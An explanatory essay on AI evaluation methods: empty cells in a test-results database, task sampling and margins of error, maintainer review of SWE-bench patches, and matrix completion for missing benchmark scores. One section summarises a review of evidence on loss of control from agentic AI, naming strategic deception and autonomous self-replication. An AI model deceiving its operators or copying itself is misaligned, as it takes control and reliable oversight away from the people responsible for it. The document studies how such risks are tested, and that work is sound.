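Evaluation Cards, a database of AI test results, has the strictest public policy on blank cells. It is run by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states the database's first principle: "We do not impute." If a developer did not publish a score, the coalition leaves the cell empty rather than estimating a value or copying one from elsewhere. Every score must link to the document it came from. If a developer and an outside tester have both published results for the same model and benchmark, the database shows them side by side.

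The EvalEval Coalition's *A Guide for Everyone* warns that "Blanks are not zeros" and that an empty cell means nobody reported a result. The version for officials, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, adds that a missing result is not evidence of safety. It suggests officials say that the database contains no reported safety evaluations for a given model as of a given date, which is a statement they can defend.

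*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in June 2026. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, or 1.4% of the 3.7 million possible pairs. Many of the pairs without results interest no one, such as an old, small model on a new agent benchmark. But even GPT-5 has results on only 118 of the 635 benchmarks.

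Most of the paper's findings concern missing details about tests that do have a score. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with two basic settings needed to repeat it, temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) and maximum output length. For agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of results, and no agent result included its plan or its limits. Since the budget is part of a configuration, a reader can't tell exactly which cell of the grid such a score belongs in.

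For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outside testers, developers documented none of the basic test settings, while outside testers documented 16.6% of them on average.

Independent checks are also rare. Only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Different organisations had scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. In one of the larger discrepancies, one organisation reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in different sizes, so these scores may not be for the same model. The developer's own result was the only one for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

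A blank in Evaluation Cards is weaker evidence of a gap than the guides imply. Reuel and colleagues say the database is still growing and incomplete, so some empty cells have scores published elsewhere. The software that matches different spellings of the same name can also create false blanks by splitting one benchmark into two. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. "No result in this database" would be a safer label than "nobody reported this".

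### The case for leaving cells blank

The main argument for the coalition's rule is that a blank, unlike an estimate, can't be biased by the reason the data are missing. If developers leave out their worst results, a method trained on published scores will tend to overestimate the missing ones, and outsiders can't reliably measure by how much.

Filled cells can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Higgins and colleagues show that in medicine, giving missing patients the average outcome of their group and then treating those outcomes as observed leaves the estimate the same but shrinks its standard error. Similarly, if an agent solved 40 of the 50 tasks it was tested on in a 100-task benchmark, filling in the other 50 at the same rate would cut the standard error from 5.7 points to 4 without any new runs. Analysts can correct for this, but only if they know which cells are estimates,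 and that label can easily get lost when someone copies a score into another table.

Critics can reply that readers will fill in the blanks anyway. A company that has to choose an agent will form some view of how well A browses, perhaps by assuming that an agent good at coding is good at everything. An evaluator who knows the data could probably make a better guess. But the evaluator can still help without putting a number in the cell, by saying that A needs more than 30% on browsing to beat B's average. This works well with one blank, but nobody will work through the 517 benchmarks on which GPT-5 has no result, so the objection is stronger for a large grid.

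A related complaint is that a blank throws away real evidence. A beat B by five points on both shared benchmarks and B got 40 on browsing, so treating zero and 100 as equally believable scores for A seems too cautious. Defenders of the blank can answer that anyone can still estimate A's browsing score from the measured scores, and that putting the estimate in a separate column with a margin of error protects the record of what people measured. Even so, the rule has a real drawback when evaluators left a cell empty only to save money, because the other scores are then more likely to be a fair guide.

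The most serious objection to the rule that blanks are not zeros is that developers can use blanks to hide weak results. If A's developer has privately measured 30% on browsing, A's full average is 60%, the same as B's. By keeping that score private, the developer can advertise an average of 75% without penalty. Counting the blank as zero would remove the incentive to hide the score, but it would also penalize a small developer who couldn't afford the test. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it would backfire by making the model look safe.

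The coalition displays the gaps prominently because it considers a missing safety result informative. How informative it is depends on whether the developer had the chance to run the test and what it would have cost, and a blank cell shows neither. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena go further by permanently publishing every submitted result and banning retractions. That would deal with hidden scores on a leaderboard that runs the tests itself. Developers that run tests in-house would have to announce in advance which benchmarks they plan to run, so that outsiders could see which scores never appeared. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

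## When tested tasks can stand for untested ones

When a benchmark score covers only some of the tasks, evaluators rarely mark the rest unproven. Reading HAL's 50-task score as a score for all of SWE-bench Verified means estimating the results on the other 450 tasks. The quality of that estimate depends on how the 50 tasks were chosen as well as on the small size of the sample.

### What makes tasks representative

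Representative tasks are chosen so that the success rate on them estimates the success rate on the target domain, the whole set of tasks a claim is about. The same tasks can represent one domain but not another. For example, fifty bug reports from SWE-bench Verified may represent that benchmark well but provide little evidence of how an agent would design a new program.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 short tasks and 100 long ones, and an agent solves 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. Its overall success rate is 70%. An evaluator who can run only 100 of the 500 tasks might choose them in several ways.

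A random sample gives every task the same chance of selection. Any one sample may contain too many easy or hard tasks, but the average over all possible samples is exactly 70%. This works for every agent, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which tasks are hard.

An evaluator who knows the categories can sample from each one. With 50 short and 50 long tasks, the agent would solve about 40 short and 15 long, for a raw success rate of 55%. Weighting each category's success rate by its share of the benchmark corrects this: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. Sampling 80 short tasks and 20 long ones gives the same answer without weights. If the evaluator draws at random within each category, this usually gives a more accurate estimate than a plain random sample, because the number of long tasks no longer varies by chance.

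Task sets designed to rank agents favour tasks that about half of earlier agents solved, since a task that every agent solves doesn't help to rank them. An agent much like its predecessors will score near 50% on such a set, even if it solves 70% of the full benchmark.

Finally, a convenience sample consists of whatever tasks were easy to get or cheap to run. If the evaluator skips the long tasks to save money, the agent in the example scores 80%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes many benchmarks as convenience samples of existing data, built without specifying the domain they are supposed to cover. A convenience sample may happen to give the right answer, but its scores can't show whether it has.

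### From a score to a claim about real work

Michael Kane, a researcher in educational testing, treated the use of a test score as an argument with separate inferences, each needing its own evidence. In agent evaluations, one inference is from the tested tasks to the rest of the benchmark, or to more tasks of the same kind. Another is from the benchmark to real work.

Stanford AIMS Lab makes a similar distinction and points out that running more tasks strengthens only inferences about similar tasks. Its example is a coding benchmark made from problems on a popular tutorial site. Repeated runs give nearly the same ranking, but the top models are the ones trained on the site. Adding more problems from the site would make the scores more precise without making them better evidence of coding ability.

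*New Report*, the US standards agency NIST's summary of its 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger set of similar questions that the benchmark samples. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish a single number without saying which accuracy it measures.

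### An agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500, and the agent passes 70. For the wider population of similar tasks, the usual formula for a 95% margin gives

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 9.0 percentage points.

For the benchmark itself, the evaluator already has results for 100 of the 500 tasks, so only the other 400 are uncertain. Multiplying the margin of error by √((500 − 100) / (500 − 1)), or 0.895, reduces it to 8.0 points. The evaluator can report 70%, with a range of 62% to 78% for the benchmark and 61% to 79% for similar tasks.

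The difference between the two margins grows as the evaluator tests more of the benchmark. If the agent attempted all 500 tasks and passed 350, its benchmark score would have no sampling error, but the margin for similar tasks would still be 4 points.

The 8-point margin applies to the score the agent would get in one pass through all 500 tasks. If the agent always solves the same tasks, that score is also its long-run average. But if it has a 70% chance of solving each task, it would solve a different set on a second pass, and the margin for its long-run average on the benchmark goes back up to 9 points.

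NIST demonstrates a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. It does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning questions. On the part about reading tables, they were fairly consistent on any one question but did better on some questions than on others. On the part about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on any one question, but their accuracy differed less between questions. The method also gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 language models answering questions, a simpler setting than agents working through long tasks.

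An evaluator who has tested an agent on 100 tasks and can afford 100 more runs should usually use them on new tasks if the aim is to estimate an average success rate. Repeating the original tasks adds nothing if the agent gets the same result on a task every time, and at best it helps as much as new tasks would.

### What related tasks do to the margins

Benchmark tasks often come in groups. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and an agent that copes well with one project's code will probably solve more of the tasks from that project. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is zero if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and one if the agent always passes or fails a whole group together. With m sampled tasks in each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

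1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the worked case, grouping doesn't change the 8-point margin for the benchmark, because the evaluator drew individual tasks at random from the full list. But the 9-point margin for similar tasks may be too small if "similar tasks" includes tasks from other software projects, because the 100 sampled tasks come from only 12 projects. If the projects are equal in size and ρ is 0.2, that margin is about 14 points. Running all 500 tasks would reduce it only to about 12, because the extra tasks come from the same 12 projects.

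Both margins widen if the evaluator draws whole groups of tasks, perhaps to install fewer projects. With ten randomly chosen groups of ten tasks and the same ρ, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The benchmark margin rises from about 8 points to 13, and the margin for similar tasks from about 9 to 15.

### Fourteen ways to choose the tasks

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) checked how well part of an agent benchmark predicts the whole. They collected published task-by-task results for ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each. They selected 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks using fourteen strategies and compared each agent's success rate on the selection with its rate on the full benchmark.

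One strategy was random sampling. The others selected tasks using information about the tasks, such as their text, without any agent's results. Category Partition sorted tasks by features such as project, length and whether the text contained an error trace, then took one task from each category in turn. Adaptive Random chose each new task to be as different as possible from those already selected. A strategy aimed at finding failures asked a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty and took the hardest tasks first.

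The table gives the median error across agents, in percentage points, when the selection contains 20% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Random | Category Partition | Adaptive Random | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 17.2 |
| SWE-bench Mini | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
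| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 29.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| GAIA | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Online Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 26.5 |

Category Partition had the lowest median error of any strategy on five benchmarks and beat random sampling on seven. But on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, it was 9.6 points worse than random sampling. Adaptive Random also beat random sampling on seven benchmarks, usually by a smaller margin, and was never more than 0.3 points worse.

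The case for Category Partition is weaker than its record suggests. It picks one fixed set of tasks per benchmark, so a lucky set lowers the error for many agents at once. The figures for random selection are averages over 100 draws, and a single random draw would beat that average about 57% of the time. Asgari and colleagues report that Category Partition's advantage is statistically significant, but their test treats 298 agent-benchmark pairs as separate evidence, even though 101 of them come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where every agent gets the same selected tasks.

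Category Partition's errors also don't shrink reliably as the selection grows. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error of random sampling falls from 5.0 points with 10% of the tasks to 3.3 with 20% and 1.6 with half. Category Partition's median error falls from 3.2 to 1.8, then rises to 2.8. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it stays between 3.3 and 3.8, while random sampling's falls from 6.1 to 2.1.

Errors that persist like this suggest bias. One obvious source is that the method takes categories in turn, which gives a small category as much weight as a large one. Of the 89 categories Asgari and colleagues found in SWE-bench Verified, 30 contain a single task, while the five largest hold 35% of the benchmark. In a selection of 100 tasks, those five can supply at most ten. The method also takes the longest tasks in each category first, and longer tasks can be much harder. Among one project's tasks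 without an error trace or a named exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 15% of the shortest and half of the longest. Weighting the categories by size would correct the imbalance between them, but not the preference for long tasks within each one.

The study's most favourable example is GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, where Category Partition cut the cost from $225 to $47 and missed the full success rate by 0.8 points. For this agent, about one random sample in five would have come at least as close, and a random sample typically costs about $45. Across the 13 agents on that benchmark, Category Partition's median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator who has run only 100 tasks can't know whether the selection was lucky.

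With random sampling, a formula can at least predict the error reliably. For an agent that solves about 73% of the 500 tasks, it predicts an average error of about 3.2 points from a random sample of 100, and Asgari and colleagues measured 3.3. The formula doesn't apply to the fixed selections, so estimating their likely error requires past results on other agents.

### Why hunting for failures lowers the score

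Choosing the hardest tasks first finds more failures, as its designers intended. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with an average of 27 for random samples. This gives developers nearly twice as many failures to study from the same number of runs, although the hard tasks cost more.

The agent's success rate on those tasks is 47%, compared with 72.8% on the full benchmark. The selection favours tasks that look hard, which the agent is more likely to fail. The 400 tasks left out are easier, and the agent fails 83 of them, or 21%. Selecting more tasks reduces this bias slowly. The median error for the 13 agents is 31 points with 10% of the tasks and still 11 points with half of them.

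Weighting can't fully correct the estimate, because the easiest tasks had no chance of being selected. To find failures and still estimate the success rate fairly, an evaluator could sample tasks at random, with higher probabilities for hard ones, and weight each result by the inverse of its task's selection probability. Human difficulty labels may be a poor basis for setting those probabilities. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for language models.

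### From passing tests to acceptable code

Suppose an agent attempts every task in SWE-bench Verified and passes 70%, with no sampling error. A software company still wants to know how many of the agent's patches it could use.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project). They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and weren't told who had written each patch.

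The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

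Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers only models released up to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

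In its main analysis, METR filled some untested cells by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. In a check covering 27 issues, maintainers found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for that error rate gave similar results. But METR didn't choose the 27 issues at random, and with one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

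The 24-point gap may not hold for other projects. The three projects are a convenience sample, because METR found its maintainers by cold email. They contain 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 are close to their scores on the full set. This suggests that the tasks are similarly difficult, but not that the maintainers of the other nine projects would be equally strict. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR gives the average gap a standard error of 2.7 points by resampling individual patches. This doesn't account for differences between projects, so the uncertainty for a new project must be much larger.

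A company also can't just cut every agent's score in half, because the gap depends on the agent. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. Its time horizon was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's when judged by the automated tests (39 minutes against 35), but shorter when judged by the maintainers (2 minutes against 4). METR warns that these horizon estimates are unstable, so the reversal may be noise, but it shows how a benchmark could rank two agents in the wrong order for a particular use.

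In other kinds of work, a single obstacle can matter more than the average score. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that kept getting stuck on pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, even as their other skills improved. If nearly every site a company uses has a CAPTCHA, a benchmark where few sites have one is a poor predictor of how often the agent will succeed there.

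### Domains with no list of tasks

An evaluator could sample from a software project's backlog of real bug reports. Nobody has a list of all the situations in which an AI system might deceive its operators, so researchers can't sample them at random or calculate a margin of error. They have to judge whether the tests cover the important kinds of case.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) made that judgement for 19 studies. They use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They looked at eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, in which a model makes and maintains copies of itself. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs to rate.

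Three of the authors rated how fully each study covered its property. They gave 24 of the 25 pairs the middle rating, "proceed with caution", which in their scoring guide means that the tests capture a core element but miss others. The only pair to get the top rating for coverage was from a study of situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. The models in that study mostly failed the tests. No pair got the top rating for whether its findings would carry over to real use.

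The ratings are better evidence of a general weakness than of differences between the studies. Nearly 79% of individual ratings, across coverage and the other criteria, were in the middle category. The boundary between the middle and lowest ratings is also unclear. The scoring guide's example of insufficient coverage is a test of autonomous replication that uses isolated subtasks without ever combining them. One of the replication studies tested subtasks of this kind, yet two of the three raters gave it the middle rating.

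Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limits, not that the risk is small. They assessed studies found up to August 2025, so the ratings don't cover tests of newer systems. More testing would fill some gaps, but they warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. An evaluator can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it would copy itself, so some of the most important cells may stay untested whatever the budget.

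## Predicting a missing benchmark score from other scores

We can estimate an agent's score on a benchmark from a sample of its tasks only if the agent has attempted some of them. Agent A in the invented grid has attempted no browsing tasks, so any estimate of its browsing score has to come from other benchmarks and other agents.

A leads B by five points on both benchmarks they share (80 to 75 on coding and 70 to 65 on data work), so the simplest estimate adds that lead to B's browsing score:

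40 + 5 = 45.

This additive rule assumes that the gap between two agents is the same on every benchmark. If A's tools suit code and B's suit websites, the assumption is wrong, and A's other two scores don't reveal the error. The rule can also predict impossible scores. If B had scored 97 on browsing, the rule would put A at 102.

Even if the assumption holds, the estimate of 45 is rough. With 100 tasks per benchmark and independent results, its standard error from chance alone is about 6.6 points.

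With more agents in the grid, an evaluator can see how much the gaps vary and look for patterns in the variation. Using such patterns to predict missing scores is called matrix completion. Recommendation systems use it to guess how someone would rate a film they haven't seen.

### How BenchPress fills in a grid

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a matrix-completion method called BenchPress and tested it on their filtered grid of public scores, which has 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Twenty-six of the benchmarks involve agents or tool use. BenchPress estimates each empty cell in five steps:

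1. It converts each percentage score s to a logit, log(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where models bunch together.
2. It standardizes each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, on easy and hard benchmarks alike.
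3. It adds an offset for the model (how far its average is from the overall average) and an offset for the benchmark. This is the additive rule again, on the new scale.
4. It adds a correction for the particular pairing of model and benchmark.
5. It reverses the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to the formula

x̂ = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄ᵦ − x̄) + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂),

where x̂ is the predicted standardized score, x̄ the average of all known scores, x̄ₘ the model's average and x̄ᵦ the benchmark's. The last bracket is the correction. Each model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two of its own, v₁ and v₂.

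To find these numbers, BenchPress starts with random values for the models and solves for the benchmark values that best reproduce the known scores. It then holds the benchmark values fixed, solves for the model values, and repeats. A penalty on large values makes the method less likely to fit noise, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions from ten random starts.

Suppose a model averages 0.5 on the standardized scale, and a browsing benchmark has an average logit of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The overall and benchmark averages are about zero after step 2, so the model's standardized prediction without a correction is 0.5. This converts to a logit of −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, or 50%. If the model's two numbers are 0.4 and −0.5 and the benchmark's are 0.25 and 0.6, the correction is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2. The standardized prediction falls to 0.3, which converts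 to a logit of −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.16, or 46%.

The logit step alone would prevent the impossible score of 102. Adding A's average lead in logits to B's hypothetical score of 97 gives 97.7, and adding it to B's actual score of 40 gives 46.

### Why two numbers per model

A correction of this form has "rank 2" because it adds two patterns, each a list of model values multiplied by a list of benchmark values. A higher rank can describe more peculiarities of each model, but it requires more data and is more likely to fit noise.

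Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two patterns (rank 2) by hiding known scores and trying to recover them with a simpler completion method. The error was lowest with two patterns and rose with more. They also removed the 17 newest models and used older models to predict each one separately. In that test, two patterns were still best on the logit scale, but one, two and three patterns did about equally well on raw scores.

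In blocks of the grid that had no missing scores, two patterns explained more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways. The block with the most models, 42, covers only four benchmarks.

The main pattern in the completed grid is general ability, which runs from small and old models to frontier models. Every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The second pattern contrasts coding and long-context tests with competition mathematics and web-search agent tests. A model like A that is good at coding might therefore get a lower browsing estimate than its overall ability would suggest.

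### How close the estimates come

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the additive rule on standardized scores and 10.0 for guessing each benchmark's average.

They repeated the test on an updated version of the public grid from August 2026 and on two other collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever.

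| Grid | Models × benchmarks | Median error of guessing the benchmark's average or median | Median error of BenchPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores, May 2026 | 84 × 133 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Public scores, August 2026 | 129 × 253 | not given | 4.4 |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

BenchPress's error is lowest on HELM and Every Eval Ever, but on HELM it is only about a point more accurate than a simple guess.

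Some of the 4.6 points may come from noise in the scores, which prevents any method from predicting them perfectly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by one to three points, and that a different scaffold can move a score by more than five.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for small sets of benchmarks that would predict a model's other scores. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set gave 4.55. None of the best five is an agent benchmark, so an evaluator could in principle estimate agent scores without running an agent. But the 3.93 figure includes the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and the five were chosen using the same grid of scores they were tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against expecting the same error on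 new data.

For choosing between models, their order matters more than their exact scores. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. Over all pairs that weren't tied, it was right 83.8% of the time. Each pair had at least one predicted score, but the other could be real.

The 92.1% figure is hard to use because it applies to pairs whose true scores differ by five points, and nobody knows the true gap before running the test. A predicted lead of five points could come from a true lead of one. Many of the pairs are also easy to rank, since the grid includes both GPT-5.5 and models small enough to run on a phone. Picking out the leaders is harder. On the median benchmark, BenchPress's predicted top tenth contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

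### Predicting a newly released model

The tests above let BenchPress learn from models released after the one it was predicting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they gave BenchPress scores from earlier models only, plus a few of the new model's own scores chosen at random, and had it predict the rest. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

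The improvement from five to ten revealed scores is partly an artefact of the scoring, because revealed scores count as predictions with zero error, as with the best five benchmarks. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the grid, so when ten are revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the eleven real errors. BenchPress's reported error for that model is 0.5 points, which is almost no evidence of how large a typical error is.

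The seven models with 25 or fewer scores have reported errors of 0.5 to 1.8 points after ten scores are revealed. The three with more than 60 scores, where ten zeros make little difference, have errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points. So the realistic error with ten known scores is probably closer to five points than to 2.57. The one-score and five-score results are less affected, and a median error of about five points from five scores is still useful for deciding which benchmarks to run first.

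### The misses a median hides

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use median errors because a few large misses would dominate an average. The median is a reasonable measure of typical accuracy, but half of all errors are larger than it, and it doesn't show how much larger. Someone relying on a single estimate also needs to know how large the misses get.

To build 90% prediction intervals, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small model to predict the size of each estimate's error, then scaled its predictions so that 90% of the errors on other hidden scores fell inside the interval. These intervals are 27.0 points wide, or about 13.5 points either side of the estimate. The 80% intervals are 19.6 points wide. If the errors followed a bell curve and had a median size of 4.6 points, about 11 points either side would cover 90% of them, so large misses seem to be more common than they would be under a bell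 curve.

An interval 27 points wide, centered on A's estimated 45, would run from about 31 to 59. That includes B's 40, so it doesn't show which agent is better at browsing. It barely excludes 30, the score at which A's overall average would equal B's. A proper interval for A would be wider because A has only two known scores, while every model in BenchPress's grid has at least 15.

In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, increasing the number of models with known scores on the target benchmark from five to twenty narrowed the 80% interval from 32.3 to 23.0 points. Most of the narrowing came from the first five extra scores.

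The clearest figure for agent benchmarks is for ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can make complicated sequences of function calls. It is one of the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found hardest to predict from a single other benchmark. Its best single predictor, TAU-bench Airline, had a median error of 11.4 points. That error comes from a simple regression between the two benchmarks. BenchPress uses more information, so its error may be lower.

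A strong correlation between two agent benchmarks can also be misleading. WideSearch, which tests web search, has a correlation of 0.99 with GDPval, which covers professional work. But only five models, all frontier models, have scores on both, and the more generally capable ones do better on everything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation therefore does not show that one skill predicts the other.

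### Which estimates to trust

The same small model can rank estimates by how reliable they are likely to be. It bases this ranking on whether other prediction methods agree with BenchPress, and on how much data the grid has on the evaluated model, the benchmark and their closest matches. For the 20% of hidden scores whose estimates it ranked as most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. For the top 60%, it was 3.10 points.

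An evaluator could accept the trusted estimates and spend the budget on running the remaining tests. But some estimates may be accurate because the models' scores differ little. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that benchmarks are easier to predict when scores vary less between models, and the small model takes this into account. If every model scores between 90 and 94 on a test, a guess of 92 is never off by more than two points, but it is useless for choosing between them.

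Errors in points are also hard to compare between benchmarks. In the one-to-one regressions, the median error on OmniDocBench, a document-reading test, was 2.4 points, which was 132% of a typical score. On Beyond AIME, a mathematics test, an error of 1.6 points was about 2% of a typical score.

### Scores that nobody has published

All of BenchPress's tests hide a published score and check whether the method can recover it, but evaluators would use BenchPress to predict unpublished scores. If developers withhold or avoid bad results, the unpublished scores differ from the published ones, and BenchPress may predict them less accurately.

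Suppose that on some benchmark, half of all models score 10 points above what their other results suggest and half score 10 points below, and that developers publish only the high scores. A method that learns from the published scores will add 10 points to its prediction for every model. Testing the method by hiding published scores and predicting them will show no error, even though its predictions for the unpublished scores are all 20 points too high.

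Real reporting is less extreme, but the tests can't show how much less. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that standard matrix-completion methods assume the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. They trained a neural network on artificial grids, including some where the chance of a gap depends on the missing value. It beat a standard regression method on two of four sets of language-model scores and lost on the other two. Such training helps only if the artificial gaps resemble the real ones, which nobody can confirm from the published scores.

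Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept part of this objection. They note that the grid over-represents popular models and benchmarks, and that the scores developers report for their own models may be too high. They say BenchPress predicts the score that public results suggest, which may differ from what a controlled test would find. They argue that it is still useful because a rough idea of where a model stands is enough to decide whether to run the benchmark.

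That defence works for planning. If a model's estimated score is too high, a developer may waste money on a test or skip a useful one, but no false result is recorded. The defence works less well if someone publishes the estimate or buys an agent because of it.

BenchPress's error was lower on HELM than on the public grid. This is some reassurance, because HELM's organisers run the tests themselves and developers can't pick which of their scores appear. But 43% of the HELM grid is empty, and a test on the filled cells can't show what the missing scores would be.

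An evaluator could answer the objection by running some of the empty cells. They could pick 30 at random, write down the predictions and then run the tests. At HAL's average of about $190 a run, this would cost about $5,700. If individual errors have a standard deviation of about nine points, 30 runs would measure the average bias to within about three points. Some cells can't be run because a model has been withdrawn or can't take the test, so the result would apply only to the rest.

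### Models and benchmarks with no close match

BenchPress also depends on having similar models to learn from. Its typical error varies about 40-fold across the 84 models. Its predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores closely tracked the target model's. Predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third instead of the middle third.

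Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the method can't reliably predict scores for a model without a close match in the grid. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which also found that predictions are reliable only for models that perform similarly to those the predictor was trained on.

This is a problem because an unusual model is often the one most worth testing. If a new training method made an agent much better at browsing but no better at anything else, BenchPress would still predict an ordinary browsing score, and only a test would reveal the improvement. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also say that two patterns describe the current grid but may not be enough for future models.

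Unusual benchmarks are also a problem for prediction. Almost every benchmark in BenchPress's grid closely resembles another. Of the 132 that share enough models with another benchmark to compare, 127 have a correlation of at least 0.85 with their closest match, although some of these correlations are based on as few as five models. The grid includes three versions of Humanity's Last Exam and several years of the same mathematics contests, so some hidden scores are easy to recover from a closely related benchmark. Removing the closely related benchmarks made the predictions significantly worse.

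Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, tested what happens when no model has a score on the target benchmark. They used a grid of 285 models, mostly ones that take both images and text, and 28 benchmarks. They removed all the benchmarks in one category, such as mathematics or reading text in images, and tried to predict them with ordinary matrix factorization, which describes models and benchmarks by lists of numbers but has no separate offsets. Its error was 42 to 48 points. (They average two error measures, the mean absolute error and one that gives large misses more weight, so this isn't directly comparable with BenchPress's medians.)

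An error of this size is expected because, without any scores for a benchmark, the method has no evidence to move its predictions far from their starting point. BenchPress avoids this case by requiring scores from at least eight models on every benchmark.

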